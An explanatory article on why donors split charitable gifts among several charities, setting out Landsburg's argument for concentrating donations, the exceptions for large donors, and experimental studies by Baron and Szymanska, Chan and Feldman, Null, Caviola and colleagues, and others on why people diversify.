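# Diversification bias in charitable giving: why donors split gifts, and whether they should

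## Why would giving to one charity do more good than splitting?

Splitting means dividing one donor's giving among two or more charities, while concentrating means giving it all to one. Many donors split out of habit, giving a little each to cancer research, famine relief and the local hospice. Since the late 1990s, some economists and philosophers have argued that this habit wastes money when the donor has ordinary means. The argument was well received in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.

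Diversification bias is choosing variety where it does not serve the chooser's own goal. The reasons to suspect that spreading things out can be an error, and not just a taste, come partly from research on snacks. *Diversification Bias* (Read and Loewenstein, 1995) started from an earlier experiment in which people chose three snacks to eat on three different days. Of those who chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who chose on each day. Read and Loewenstein repeated the experiment with students and later asked the advance planners whether they wished they had chosen differently. Of the 37 who did, 31 wanted less variety. In a separate test with trick-or-treaters, all 13 children who took two chocolate bars at one house took two different ones, while only 12 of the 25 who took one bar at each of two neighbouring houses did so.

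Thaler and Benartzi (2001), in *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans*, showed that some retirement savers follow a cruder version, the 1/N heuristic, dividing their contributions evenly across the N funds their plan offers. A saver who does this puts 80% of her money in stocks if the plan has four stock funds and one bond fund, but 20% if it has one stock fund and four bond funds, even though her appetite for risk is the same. Psychologists now study giving in a similar way. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, treat diversification between charities as one of several biases that can make donations inefficient.

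Whether it is fair to call splitting a "bias" depends on what the donor wants. Splitting a gift among ten charities may suit someone who gives for the pleasure of it. The argument for giving to one charity applies to donors who want their money to do as much good as possible.

### The next dollar

Cost-effectiveness is the good done per dollar. A donor who looks it up will usually find an average, which is the total good a charity has done divided by its total spending. But her gift will fund what the charity does next, so she needs to know the marginal benefit, which is the good done by the next dollar the charity receives.

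The two figures can rank charities differently. Suppose charity B has spent $1 million and saved 200 lives, at $5,000 each, but has already reached all the villages near its clinics, so another $50,000 would save only four people. Charity A has saved only 100 lives with its $1 million, but its next $50,000 would save five, so a donor with $50,000 should give to A.

A charity's size can also mislead a donor. A gift of $1,000 might double a tiny charity's income but barely change a large one's, so the money seems to matter more at the tiny charity. *Should you only donate to one charity?* (2013), an article from Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away a tenth of their income, argues that donors should judge a gift by how much good the extra money does, not by the percentage it adds to the budget.

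If the donor splits her money evenly, her $25,000 at A saves 2.5 lives on average and her $25,000 at B saves two, for a total of 4.5. Giving all $50,000 to A would save five, so splitting saves 10% fewer lives. Economists call this loss an opportunity cost. Schubert and Caviola (2024), in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, argue that donors often overlook it because they see the good that B does with their money but not the greater good that A would have done.

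The general rule is short. As long as each charity's marginal benefit stays about the same over the size of the gift, an equal split achieves this fraction of the possible good:

average cost-effectiveness of the chosen charities ÷ cost-effectiveness of the best one

For A and B, that fraction is 4.5 ÷ 5, or 90%. Experts on global poverty estimated that the best charities do roughly a hundred times as much good per dollar as the average one. If two charities differ by that much, an equal split achieves 50.5 ÷ 100, or 50.5%, of the good the donor could have done. Splitting between two charities can't do much worse than that, because half the money still goes to the better one, but splitting among more can. With one excellent charity and nine that are each a hundredth as good, an equal split among all ten achieves 10.9 ÷ 100, or about 11%, of what was possible.

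The same rule shows when splitting hardly matters. If the second charity is 98% as good as the first, an even split loses 1%.

### Landsburg's argument

None of this yet rules out giving the first $100 to the best charity and the next $100 to another. The economist Steven Landsburg (1997) argued against splitting gifts this way in *Giving your all*, a column for the online magazine Slate. He imagined a donor who gives $100 to CARE, an anti-poverty charity, and plans to give $100 to the American Cancer Society the next day. By choosing CARE first, she has judged it the better place for $100. The problem of starving children is so large that, after her gift, the next child needs help just as badly as the last. Landsburg concluded that the second $100 should also go to CARE, and that sending it to the Cancer Society amounts to admitting that the first gift was a mistake.

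Landsburg argues that the donor shouldn't split her gifts just because she doesn't know which charity is better. She didn't know yesterday either, when she made her best guess from the information she had. If that information hasn't changed, she has no reason to change her guess.

Suppose Landsburg then tells the donor that he is giving $100 to CARE today. She presumably wouldn't decide that CARE no longer needs her money and send it all to the Cancer Society instead. But CARE can do exactly as much with his $100 as with hers, so if his gift doesn't change her first choice, her own gift of the same size shouldn't either. Landsburg concluded that people who split either overrate what their $100 achieves or care more about their own satisfaction than about the recipients.

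He also supplied the mathematics. Three charities hold x, y and z dollars, and a donor has C dollars to divide among them in gifts of Δx, Δy and Δz. If she cares only about what the charities can do with their final budgets, she wants to maximise

U(x + Δx, y + Δy, z + Δz), with Δx + Δy + Δz = C

where U measures how good the outcome is. For small gifts a straight-line approximation is very close:

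U(x, y, z) + U₁Δx + U₂Δy + U₃Δz

Here U₁, U₂ and U₃ are the marginal benefits of a dollar to each charity. She can't change the first term, but moving a dollar from one charity to another with a higher marginal benefit always raises the total, and by the same amount each time. So she maximizes the total by giving every dollar to the charity with the highest marginal benefit.

The result holds even if the donor cares about many things. U can include disease, crime and poverty in whatever proportions she likes, and one of the three marginal benefits will still be the largest. She can account for uncertainty by using the expected value of each gift, which is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The result can fail if she cares about the gifts themselves. She is then maximising a function of Δx, Δy and Δz alone, and her gifts aren't small compared with the starting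 point of zero, so splitting may suit her well.

The same algebra applies to Read and Loewenstein's snacks. A second orange is less appealing straight after the first, so variety makes sense at a single sitting. If the snacks are eaten far enough apart, appetite recovers between them, the value of the bundle becomes a simple weighted sum, and the best bundle contains only the favourite. One donor's $100 is too small to noticeably reduce the total need among hungry children, so diminishing returns give the donor no reason to split it.

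Landsburg judged whether a gift was small by comparing it with the charity's endowment. *On charities and linear utility*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that he never explained why that comparison was relevant. The size of the gift matters because of how fast the marginal benefit falls as the money arrives. A commenter there offered a more usable test, which is that the best charity's marginal benefit must not fall during the gift by more than its initial lead over the second-best. Charity A at first saves five lives per $50,000 and B saves four, so a donor can keep giving to A until it drops to four.

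The essay also raised the possibility that charities work better together. If one buys vaccines and another buys the refrigerators to keep them cold, splitting a donation between them might do more good than giving it all to either one. This is right in principle, but it rarely matters for an ordinary donor, because each of her gifts is too small to have much effect on how much good the other does. Both charities plan their spending over years, and $1,000 adds only 0.01% to an endowment of $10 million.

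A better objection concerns C. In *On giving to charity*, a published reply to Landsburg, Felix Salmon asked why the total should be fixed. Some people who give to three charities would not have given the whole sum to one. The formula above gives the increase in donations needed to make up for splitting. With A and B, an even split does as much good as concentrating if it leads the donor to give 11% more. If one charity did a hundred times as much good per dollar as the other, she would have to give 98% more. So Salmon's objection has force when the charities are nearly equal, but not much when they are far apart.

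### What about investors?

Financial advisers tell people to diversify, so a donor might reasonably ask why charity should be different. A saver who puts $100,000 into one company whose shares will either double or become worthless, with equal chances, has a 50% chance of an old age in poverty. If she divides the money between two such companies whose fortunes are independent, her chance of losing everything falls to 25%, and her expected wealth is still $100,000. She is better off because money for food and rent matters more to her than money for a second car.

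Put lives in place of dollars and that reason disappears. Say a programme will save ten people or none, with equal chances. Dividing the money between two such programmes makes a middling result more likely, but the expected number saved is five either way, and the tenth person's life is worth as much as the first's. If one programme has the better odds, splitting lowers the expected number. (A donor might be averse to risk in the number of lives saved, which is a separate question.)

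Landsburg argued that buying Microsoft shares largely solves the problem of owning no technology shares, so the investor can move on to something else, whereas a gift to CARE leaves hunger largely unsolved. Giving What We Can adds that the world needs a variety of charities because some approaches will fail, but this is a reason for diversity across all donors' gifts combined. A donor who thinks one approach is badly neglected should count that in its favour and then give it her entire budget.

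Expected value is the right guide, and Landsburg uses it in his algebra, but the same article mistakenly advises giving to the charity with the highest chance of being the best. Suppose one charity will certainly save five people, and another has a 40% chance of saving 20 and otherwise saves nobody. The first is more likely to save more people, but the second saves eight on average.

### Where the argument stops

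The case for concentrating weakens when a gift is large enough to fill a charity's funding gap, the amount it can spend before it has to turn to less valuable work. Kuhn (2014), in *How many causes should you give to?*, compared giving $200,000 to UNICEF with giving it to 80,000 Hours, a small careers charity. UNICEF could buy more textbooks with the money. The same gift would have covered 80,000 Hours' costs for a year, and the charity probably couldn't have grown fast enough to use it well.

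Here is how a large donor should proceed. Suppose that each further $50,000 does less good than the one before:

| $50,000 instalment | Lives saved at A | Lives saved at B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Second | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Third | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Fourth | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Fifth | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Sixth | 2.5 | 1.5 |

A donor with $100,000 or less should still give it all to A. After that, the next $50,000 would save four lives at either charity, and she should send each further $50,000 wherever it saves more. With $300,000, she should give $200,000 to A and $100,000 to B, which saves 24.5 lives. Another $50,000 would then save three lives at either charity, so she can't gain by moving money between them. Giving everything to A would save 22.5 lives, and an even split would save 24.

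Few people are in this position. Econlib (2008) describes the exceptions as donors who are both extremely wealthy and extremely generous. In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) likewise argues that the most persuasive reasons for giving to several charities apply to large grant-making institutions rather than typical individuals.

Thresholds are usually not another exception for a small donor. Suppose a clinic opens only once it has raised $1 million, so the dollar that completes the sum does far more good than the one after it. *The one charity theorem*, an informal proof of Landsburg's result, points out that a small donor seldom knows how much everyone else will give. If the other gifts are equally likely to total anything from $900,000 to $1.1 million, her $100 has a one in 2,000 chance of opening the clinic, and $200 has twice that chance. The expected benefit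 of her gift is therefore still proportional to its size.

If two charities have exactly the same marginal benefit, any division of the gift between them does equal good, so the donor can split it or give it all to one.

Giving to only one charity is hardest to justify when many small donors follow the same advice. Six people with $50,000 each who read the same ranking are together equivalent to the $300,000 donor in the table. If all six give to A, they save two fewer lives than they could have. In Kuhn's example, 100 donors have $1,000 each, and the best division of their money is $70,000 to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worms, and $30,000 to GiveDirectly, which hands out cash. The group achieves exactly that division if each donor gives $700 to the first and $300 to the second.

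Giving What We Can answers that donors would notice when the first charity's gap was filled and give to the second, and so on down the list. That works if people give at different times and can see up-to-date totals, but Kuhn doubted that they could see enough. Without that information, it makes sense for all the members of a group to split their gifts if they think alike and their combined gifts are big enough to fill a gap. That doesn't necessarily mean any one member should split on her own. If she knows that the other five have given to A, her $50,000 would save 2.5 lives there and four at B, so she should give all of it to B. Donors who can't see what the others are doing can also pool their money in a fund, whose manager sees the whole sum and can divide it as the $300,000 donor would.

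## Do donors split even when one charity is known to do more good?

Landsburg's argument applies to a donor who has already judged which charity will do more with her next dollar. Real donors seldom have good information about this, so they could be splitting their gifts because they don't know which charity is better. Baron and Szymanska (2011) ruled out this explanation in *Heuristics and Biases in Charity* by telling people which charity did more good and then asking how they would divide their money.

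They ran four online questionnaires with about 80 people each, mostly Americans. Their chapter was brief, but Chan and Feldman later rebuilt the questionnaires from the original materials and published the wording. Each questionnaire began by telling people to imagine they could comfortably give away part of their income. In the simplest item, charity A saves a life for $10,000 and charity B saves one for $12,500, and both help the same groups of people with the same problems. In another, A saves five lives for $50,000 and B saves four for the same amount. In a third, both charities try to prevent deaths from AIDS among the same patients, and A's method has a 75% chance of success while B's has a 50% chance.

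In one questionnaire, people gave a percentage split. In another, they answered four questions about each pair of charities: which allocation was right "ignoring your own feelings", which would feel best, which would be the most efficient use of the money, and which would do the most good per $1,000. Answers ranged from 1 (everything to A) to 5 (everything to B), with 3 meaning an equal split.

On average, people gave something to B, although A does more of the same work per dollar. They did so more often when asked what was right or felt best than when asked what was efficient or did the most good. Baron and Szymanska concluded from the answers of 78 people that people understood A was better and still wanted to spread their money.

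### A larger replication

Chan and Feldman repeated all four questionnaires with 1,403 Americans, about 350 for each. Theirs was a registered report, which means that reviewers approved the plan before anyone collected data, so the researchers couldn't go looking afterwards for whichever analysis gave the most striking result. The second questionnaire produced these averages:

| Charity A | Charity B | Average share given to B | Good lost |
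|---|---|---|---|
| One life per $10,000 | One life per $12,500 | 18.6% | 3.7% |
| Five lives per $50,000 | Four lives per $50,000 | 15.0% | 3.0% |
| 75% chance of success | 50% chance of success | 13.0% | 4.3% |

The last column is B's share multiplied by how far B falls short of A. In the first row, B does 80% as much good per dollar, so giving it 18.6% of the money wastes a fifth of that share, or about 3.7% of the total. With $1 million to give, the average allocation would save about 96 lives, compared with 100 if it all went to A and 90 if it were split equally. People did split, but they gave much more to the better charity, so they lost little by splitting, partly because B was not much worse.

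The first two rows describe the same ratio, since $50,000 saves five lives through A at $10,000 each and four through B at $12,500 each. B's share was higher when people compared prices than when they compared lives, and the fourth questionnaire showed the same pattern. Someone with a settled taste for variety should divide her money the same way in both cases, so some of the splitting probably comes from people who find the comparison hard to understand.

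Behind these averages, the typical respondent gave everything to A, while a minority divided the money roughly in half. Across the three items in the fourth questionnaire, 68% of the answers about what was right or felt best gave everything to A. The other 32% gave B something, and the overall average of 1.54 on the five-point scale implies that those answers averaged about 2.7, not far from an equal split.

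### Did they know they were giving up good?

When the question was about efficiency or doing the most good, 28% of answers still gave something to B, compared with 32% when it was about what was right or felt best. This difference of four percentage points is small but statistically clear, because Chan and Feldman compared answers from the same people.

Many of the people who split seem to have believed that splitting was efficient, or else they didn't distinguish between the questions, because most of the splitting shows up in both kinds of answer. If most of them had knowingly chosen to do less good, they would have answered "everything to A" when asked about efficiency, and the gap between 32% and 28% would have been wide. The four-point gap is a minimum for the share of answers in which people knowingly gave up some good, because a few people may have erred the other way and offset some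 of the knowing splitters in the average. People who have just said what is right may also be reluctant to say, two questions later, that something else would do more good.

Jonathan Berman, who reviewed the replication, suggested looking only at the people who had correctly said that giving everything to A was most efficient, and checking how many of them split. Chan and Feldman offered a different analysis in *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #775*, their exchange with the reviewers published by Peer Community in Registered Reports. For the $10,000 and $12,500 item, they used each person's view of the most efficient split to predict the split that person chose, and it accounted for 53% of the variation. They concluded that people generally gave in the way they thought most efficient. This result fits the narrow gap but leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained, and Berman's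 check would have answered the question better.

Much of the splitting in the questionnaires may therefore come from a factual mistake rather than a wish for variety. If a donor thinks an equal split saves the most lives, showing her the arithmetic could correct her.

### Careless answers

The questionnaires make splitting look more common than it is. The test compares the average gift to B with zero, the answer of someone who gives everything to A. Answers can't go below zero, so mistakes can only raise the average. Someone who clicks without reading counts as a diversifier unless she clicks on exactly zero.

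A few such people are enough to produce a "significant" result. Suppose that 339 of 357 people give everything to A and the other 18 choose an equal split without reading the question. The average share for B is then 2.5%, and under the standard test, the probability of getting an average that large by chance would be well under one in a thousand. This result would correctly show that the average isn't zero, but not what attentive donors want.

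Berman raised this problem in Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Reply to PCIRR decision letter #413*, before the replication had any data. Chan and Feldman agreed that it was a flaw in both the original method and theirs, but kept the method so that their study would match the original. In the finished paper, they conceded that inattentive answers may have inflated the effect, but argued that an effect so large was unlikely to be entirely spurious.

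They are probably right. If careless people gave B half the money on average, they would have to make up 37% of the sample to produce an average of 18.6%, and 26% to produce 13.0%. Shares that high are hard to believe, because Chan and Feldman had screened out low-quality respondents and included attention checks. The answers also don't look random, since people choosing at random among the four options that give B something would average 3.5 on the five-point scale, well above the splitters' average of 2.7. Still, nobody can say how much of the 13% to 19% is real.

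In two control items, A helps 100,000 children through one project and B helps 20,000 through each of five, so the two do equal good. People gave B an average of 46.5% in one item and 48.5% in the other, which suggests that they don't simply like charities with more projects. These averages don't rule out carelessness, because careless answers would also average about 50%.

This problem affects the comparison between 32% and 28% less, since a person who isn't reading will probably answer both kinds of question equally badly. But that comparison also shows the smallest effect.

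### One project or five?

The item with the biggest effect may not measure diversification bias. In it, Charity A puts $1 million into one project with a 75% chance of helping 10,000 children and a 25% chance of helping none. Charity B puts $200,000 into each of five projects, each with a 70% chance of helping 2,000 children. The expected number of children helped is 7,500 for A and 7,000 for B. People's answers averaged 2.6 on the five-point scale, close to an equal split, and their answers about what was right didn't reliably differ from their answers about what was efficient. In a vaguer version, which said only that A might help "many" children and that each of B's projects might help "some", B received 31% of the money.

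Chan and Feldman suggest that people found these longer descriptions harder to work through. That may be part of the reason, but A and B also carry very different risks. A has a 25% chance of helping nobody. If B's five projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. A donor who chooses B expects to help 500 fewer children but is much less likely to help none. Many people who understand expected value would accept that trade.

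Amanda Geiser, the other reviewer, made much the same objection. She doubted that it was fair to call B "less efficient", because its value depends on the donor's attitude to risk, and suggested saying that it had a lower expected value. Chan and Feldman kept "efficient", citing Baron and Szymanska's definition of it as good done per unit of money. The definition doesn't remove the problem, since a risk-averse donor and a confused one will still give the same answer.

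The item's wording also leaves open whether the projects are independent. If they all depended on the same vaccine, for example, they might succeed or fail together. B would then have a 30% chance of helping nobody and no advantage over A.

Another, simpler objection is that the scale counts a donor who gives everything to B as the strongest diversifier in the sample, even though she hasn't split her donation.

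### An experiment with real gifts

All of these answers were hypothetical, and the charities were identified only by letters. For *Warm Glow, Information, and Inefficient Charitable Giving*, the economist Clair Null had earlier run an experiment with real charities and some real money. In it, 205 people took part at 16 meetings of Kiwanis, Lions and Rotary clubs in California, whose members raise money and volunteer for good causes. Each person had $100 from Null's research grant to divide among the club and three charities that fight poverty abroad: CARE, Mercy Corps and Oxfam America.

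Members then divided the charities' share among the three in eight different situations. At the end of each meeting, Null picked one person and one decision at random and paid out the money as that person had decided. With 13 people in the room and a 12-sided die to choose the decision, each decision had about a 1 in 156 chance of being carried out. None of the money was the members' own.

In the first situation, Null's grant added $1 to every dollar given to any of the three charities. About 70% of the members gave to all three, and over 80% of those who gave to more than one divided the money equally, as the 1/N heuristic would predict. Null then changed the matching rates to 50 cents, $1 and $1.50, assigned at random, and later to 50 cents, $1 and $1.25.

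If a donor split her gift in the first situation, where match rates were equal, because she thought the charities equally good, she should give everything to whichever one later gets a better match. If she has $90 and still splits it equally at the first set of unequal rates, the charities receive $180 including the match. They would receive $225 if she gave it all to the charity with the best rate.

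Very few people moved everything:

| Response to the unequal rates | People |
|---|---|
| Gave everything to the best-matched charity among those they supported | 14 |
| Moved some money towards a better match | 62 |
| Moved some money towards a worse match | 23 |
| Responded inconsistently | 6 |
| Never changed their allocation | 44 |
| Preferred one charity throughout | 23 |
| Gave only to their club | 12 |
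| Left answers missing | 21 |

Of the 146 people who first supported more than one charity, only 11 (about 8%) concentrated their gifts. The other three of the 14 had begun with a single charity and then followed the best rate. People passed up matching funds worth about 25% of their gifts before matching. This sounds worse than the losses in the questionnaires partly because Null divides by the gifts before matching rather than by the total they could have delivered. A donor who gives $100 when the best match is $1.50 per dollar could deliver $250, so forfeiting $25 loses 25% of the gift but only 10% of the possible total.

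Even so, Null's members split far more than Chan and Feldman's respondents, about two-thirds of whom gave everything to the better charity. One reason may be that most members had heard of CARE, whereas nobody has an existing attachment to "charity B". Null also asked members to choose a split before she made one charity better, and they may have found it easier to adjust that split than to abandon it. A difference in matching rates is also less vivid than a difference in the number of lives at stake.

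Null gives three possible explanations for the 44 people who never changed their allocation: they weren't trying, they didn't understand, or they cared only about the act of giving, not what the charities received. Her data couldn't distinguish between these, so she excluded the 44 from both her estimates of why people split and the 25% figure.

### Warm glow or risk aversion?

Null considered two reasons why someone who did understand might still split. One is warm glow, the satisfaction of giving apart from what the gift achieves. If the first few dollars to each charity bring the most satisfaction, several small gifts feel better than one large one. The other is risk aversion about results. In her model, a donor tries to maximise

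α × E[Y^(1/ρ)] + (1 − α) × W(g₁, g₂, g₃)

Here Y is the total good done, E means expected value, and W is the warm glow from the three gifts g₁, g₂ and g₃. The number α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the donor cares about results as opposed to the glow. She is risk-neutral if ρ = 1 and more risk-averse the higher ρ is. If both α and ρ equal 1, she should give everything to the charity with the highest expected benefit.

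Null illustrates how risk aversion can lead a donor to split her gift, using an example in which ρ is 2 and there is no warm glow. Charity J does either one unit of good per dollar or none, with equal probability. Charity K does a quarter of a unit per dollar, but only when J fails. Giving $100 to J produces 50 units on average. The risk-averse donor prefers to give J $80 and K $20, which produces only 42.5 units on average but guarantees that she does some good.

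To tell the two motives apart, Null added risk to the experiment. In some situations each charity had a separate 20% chance of not receiving its matching funds. A risk-averse donor should respond by spreading her money more evenly, whereas someone who splits for the warm glow has no reason to change. But many people had already split evenly and couldn't spread their money any further.

Null used a second test for those people. Members could buy a guarantee that the match would arrive, for 12.5 cents per 50 cents of matching funds. The charity would then get 37.5 cents for certain instead of an 80% chance of 50 cents, which is worth 40 cents on average, so only a risk-averse donor should want the guarantee.

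In Null's final count, 60 people split because of warm glow, 29 were risk-averse, and 14 were "pure altruists" who had moved everything to the best match. On these figures, warm glow explains about two-thirds of the inefficient splitting. She regarded that as a minimum because the risk-averse people might have felt some warm glow too.

The figure is weaker than it looks because Null never measured warm glow directly. She assigned it to everyone who split inefficiently and showed no clear sign of risk aversion. Her counts imply that 30 of the 60 had uninformative results on the first test and then didn't buy the guarantee. Some may have been confused, or mildly risk-averse but unwilling to pay that price. Others may have wanted the three charities to end up with similar sums, which would also explain why some people moved money towards the worse match. Across the whole sample, 65% bought guarantees,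 so risk aversion may have been more common than the final count suggests, unless the word "guarantee" itself attracted buyers.

The published version, *Warm glow, information, and inefficient charitable giving* (2011), is more cautious. Null keeps the estimate that donors forfeited 25% of the value of their gifts, but calls the evidence on motives "suggestive" and says only that warm glow and risk aversion were both important. The two-thirds figure doesn't appear in the abstract.

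Confusion among club members can't fully explain the splitting. Null repeated the experiment with 191 people, mostly students, from a university pool of regular experimental subjects, who could keep whatever they didn't give away. Only 14 never changed their allocation, which suggests that some of the 44 club members had misunderstood the instructions. But the participants who gave were just as likely to split as the club members, and they forfeited about 30% of the value of their gifts. Null classified 75 of them as motivated by warm glow, 58 as risk-averse and 22 as pure altruists, so risk aversion was more common than among the club members.

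The last of the eight situations gives some idea of how much misunderstanding remained. One charity would receive a $3 match and the other two $1.50, and a member could pay $5 to find out which charity had the $3 match. A member with $100 who paid the $5 and gave the rest to that charity would deliver $380, against $300 for an equal split. Only 58 of the 140 people for whom the information was worth buying bought it. Null then offered a similar choice about a personal investment, and 40% of those who stood to gain turned that down too, so many of them had probably misjudged the value of the information in both cases. Another 24 people bought the information for their own investment but not for the charities.

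## Why do donors split?

A donor who splits may believe that splitting does more good, or she may know that it does less and prefer it anyway. Explaining that splitting does less good could correct the mistaken belief but might not change the preference. Chan and Feldman's questionnaires mostly suggested that donors were mistaken, but the questionnaires only recorded what people already thought. In *The many obstacles to effective giving*, Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020) corrected the belief for some randomly chosen people to see how much less they would split.

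### Mistake or preference?

In their first study, 404 Americans chose between dividing a donation across a more effective and a less effective charity and giving it all to the more effective one. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely split) to 7 (definitely concentrate), with 4 meaning unsure. Some people said which option they would personally choose, and others said which they believed was more effective. Within each group, some first read an explanation of why concentrating does more good. The average answers were:

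| Question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Which would you choose? | 3.22 | 4.83 |
| Which is more effective? | 4.23 | 5.75 |

Donors split because of both false belief and preference. The explanation moved choices by 1.61 points, which would not have happened if preference were the only cause. Choices also stayed about a point below beliefs whether or not people had read the explanation. If false belief were the only cause, people would have chosen whatever they thought most effective, and choices would have matched beliefs.

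Without the explanation, beliefs averaged close to "unsure", but people disagreed widely. The standard deviation was 2.65 on a seven-point scale, where the maximum is about 3 and evenly spread answers would give 2. Many people must have been fairly sure that splitting was better, and many others fairly sure that it was worse.

Some people also doubted the explanation, since beliefs still averaged 5.75 after it rather than 7. Informed donors fell 2.17 points short of definitely concentrating. Doubt would account for 1.25 of those points if donors simply chose what they believed was most effective, so only the remaining 0.92 points look like preference.

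A more serious worry is that the explanation gave people the answer. Someone who reads that concentrating is more effective, and then marks it as more effective, may just be repeating what she read. The second study, with 199 people, used a less persuasive text reporting the judgement of charity experts, and everyone answered both questions. Choices rose from 3.48 to 4.84, a little over half a standard deviation (d = 0.57), and beliefs about which option would save more lives rose from 4.06 to 5.49. This is reassuring, but the text still gave away the answer. Caviola and colleagues expected weaker effects outside the study, where people may forget the explanation or fail to apply it to a new case.

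In the second study, people's beliefs about lives saved accounted for 53% to 55% of the variation in their choices, almost the same as the 53% that Chan and Feldman found with a different questionnaire. The preference may come before the belief, since a donor who likes to split has a motive to persuade herself that it works. But people who read the experts' view also found concentrating more emotionally appealing than people who didn't (4.37 against 3.57), so some of the apparent taste for splitting probably rests on a belief that it works.

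Nearly everyone in both studies said they wanted their donations to do the most good for the most people. Those who wanted this most were more inclined to concentrate their donations if they had read the experts' view, but among people who hadn't read it, this wish had no reliable connection with splitting.

### What effective altruists do

Effective altruists already know the argument for concentrating, so they make a useful comparison. Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow gave the first study's task to 181 of them, and the average responses ranged from 6.15 to 6.64 across the four versions. Neither the explanation nor the choice of question made a detectable difference.

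Their real gifts look different. In one tally of answers to the 2017 survey of the effective altruism community, 44 of the 67 people who had given to any organisation (about 66%) had given to two or more. The tally covers only a small part of the survey, which collected donation data from 1,019 people, according to Thomas. It also counts organisations rather than dollars, so someone who gave $5,000 to one charity and $20 to a friend's fundraiser counts as a splitter.

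Still, some people accept the argument and split anyway. In the post *Donation-Splitting*, Freitas-Groff (2020) explained why he and a partner had again divided their donations, even though he wrote that it was generally best to give everything to the option with the highest impact. The questionnaire made concentrating easy because the researchers had already said which charity was better, which nobody tells real donors with any certainty. People who volunteer for a study of effective giving may also be keen to give the textbook answer.

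### Underestimating the difference

A donor can know that one charity is better than another and still badly misjudge by how much. In *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2020) asked 168 Americans how much money an average charity would need to save as many lives as one of the most cost-effective charities for the world's poorest people could save with $1,000. The median answer was $1,500, which implies that the best charities are 1.5 times as effective as the average one. Two other wordings of the question gave median ratios of 1.6 and 2.

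The median answer among 861 effective altruists was 50, and among 45 experts on global poverty it was 100. The experts were answering a loosely worded question written for laypeople, and they disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 14 to 200. But even 14 is far above what most laypeople guessed.

This makes the loss from splitting look small. If the best charity is only 1.5 times as good as the average one, an even split between them loses about 17% of the good the donor could have done. Many people might accept that loss for the pleasure of supporting two causes. At the experts' figure, the same split loses almost half.

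Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may be reasoning about charities from their experience of shopping. Shoppers rarely see a shop charge 100 times as much as its rivals for a similar product, because that shop would soon close. But an ineffective charity can survive for decades, because donors don't reliably move their money to better ones.

Correcting the misjudgement reduced splitting somewhat. In a further experiment, 423 people chose between giving a hypothetical $100 to a top charity and giving $60 to that charity and $40 to an average one that did similar work. Among those told that the top charity was 1.5 times as effective, 38.0% gave it everything, about the same as the 37.3% of people who received no figure. Among those told that it was 100 times as effective, 55.6% gave it everything. The other 44% still split the money, although this reduced the good it could do by almost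 40%.

The two options also make the result hard to interpret. Some people may think that a charity that is 1.5 times as good should get 1.5 times as much money, which means splitting $100 into exactly $60 and $40. If the charity is 100 times as good, the same rule gives it about $99 and the other charity $1, and the nearest option is to give it everything. Someone who followed this rule would seem to respond to how much good is lost by splitting without having thought about that loss. Caviola and colleagues mention this mistaken rule as a possible explanation, and their experiment can't rule it out.

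### Fairness

Donors may also split because leaving someone out feels unfair. Sharps and Schroeder (2019) tested this in six experiments with 2,380 people, which Behavioral Scientist's *Spreading the Wealth* summarises. In one, 294 people who were paid to take a survey could give up to $1 of that pay to real people raising money online. About 55% gave something, and 62.7% of those donors gave to every requester on the list. Afterwards, participants rated how fair, impactful and efficient it would be to spread the money. The fairness rating best predicted whether they had done so.

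People gave these ratings after they had decided, so some may have been looking for a respectable reason for their choice. A second experiment is more convincing because it varied how much the recipients had already raised. Over 200 people divided money among four borrowers who had each asked for $600 on the lending site Kiva. When all four had raised $100, 86% of participants gave something to each. When three had raised $400 and the fourth only $100, 58% gave to all four, and people tended to give more to the fourth. *The Closing-the-Gap Effect* similarly reports that donors who compare charities side by side help those farther from their goal.

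So need can make people less inclined to split, although more than half the participants still gave something to every recipient. They also seem to have cared more about equal gifts than about equal results. Sharps and Schroeder found that 18% of participants gave every recipient the same amount, while only 4% divided their money so that every recipient ended up with the same total. Landsburg's proof doesn't cover donors who care about the gifts themselves, as many of these participants apparently did.

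Across all six experiments, 78% of donors gave to more than one requester, and roughly 40% gave everyone an equal share. The requesters mostly seemed about equally deserving, so splitting didn't obviously reduce the good a donor did. The results therefore don't show that people will sacrifice much good for fairness.

Fairness is also a better reason to split a gift between people than between organisations. If a donor passes over a child who needs surgery, that child gets nothing from the donor. But in one of Baron and Szymanska's questions, both charities served the same AIDS patients, so giving some of the money to the less effective charity saved fewer patients without being fairer to any of them.

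Donors may want to look fair as well as be fair. *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers* describes two studies in which people thought better of a helper who divided his money evenly among all the organisations that had asked than of one who gave to only one. The difference was slight in one study and clear in the other. But reputation can't be the whole motive. In one of Sharps and Schroeder's experiments, 98% of participants spread their tokens among jars for children who needed medical care, even though they didn't know anyone was watching.

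### How the list shapes the gift

If people want to give every charity on a list a share, whoever writes the list has some control over where the money goes. Suppose a website shows one overseas charity and four local ones. A donor who follows the 1/N heuristic sends 20% of her money overseas. If the site first asks her to divide her gift between "overseas" and "local", she sends 50% overseas by the same rule, though the charities haven't changed.

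The length of the list also affects how much people give. In *The size and distribution of donations*, Soyer and Hogarth (2011) told 145 people in Spain that they might win €50 and could promise any part of it to organisations that help underprivileged children. People who saw three organisations promised €23.60 on average, those who saw eight promised €31.40, and those who saw 16 promised €32.60.

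In Soyer and Hogarth's first experiment, about a quarter of people gave the same amount to every organisation when the list had three or eight, but nobody did when it had 16. On the list of 16, the four best-known organisations received 92% of the money. Mercy Corps, which few participants had heard of, received an average of €5.30 on the list of three and almost nothing on the list of 16. A long list may therefore push donors away from the 1/N heuristic and towards familiar names, which are not necessarily the most effective organisations. But the formal tests showed no reliable change in how unequal the gifts were, and Soyer and Hogarth call this evidence ambiguous. In a second experiment, with 505 people and a list of campaigns run by Unicef, gifts became more equal as the list grew.

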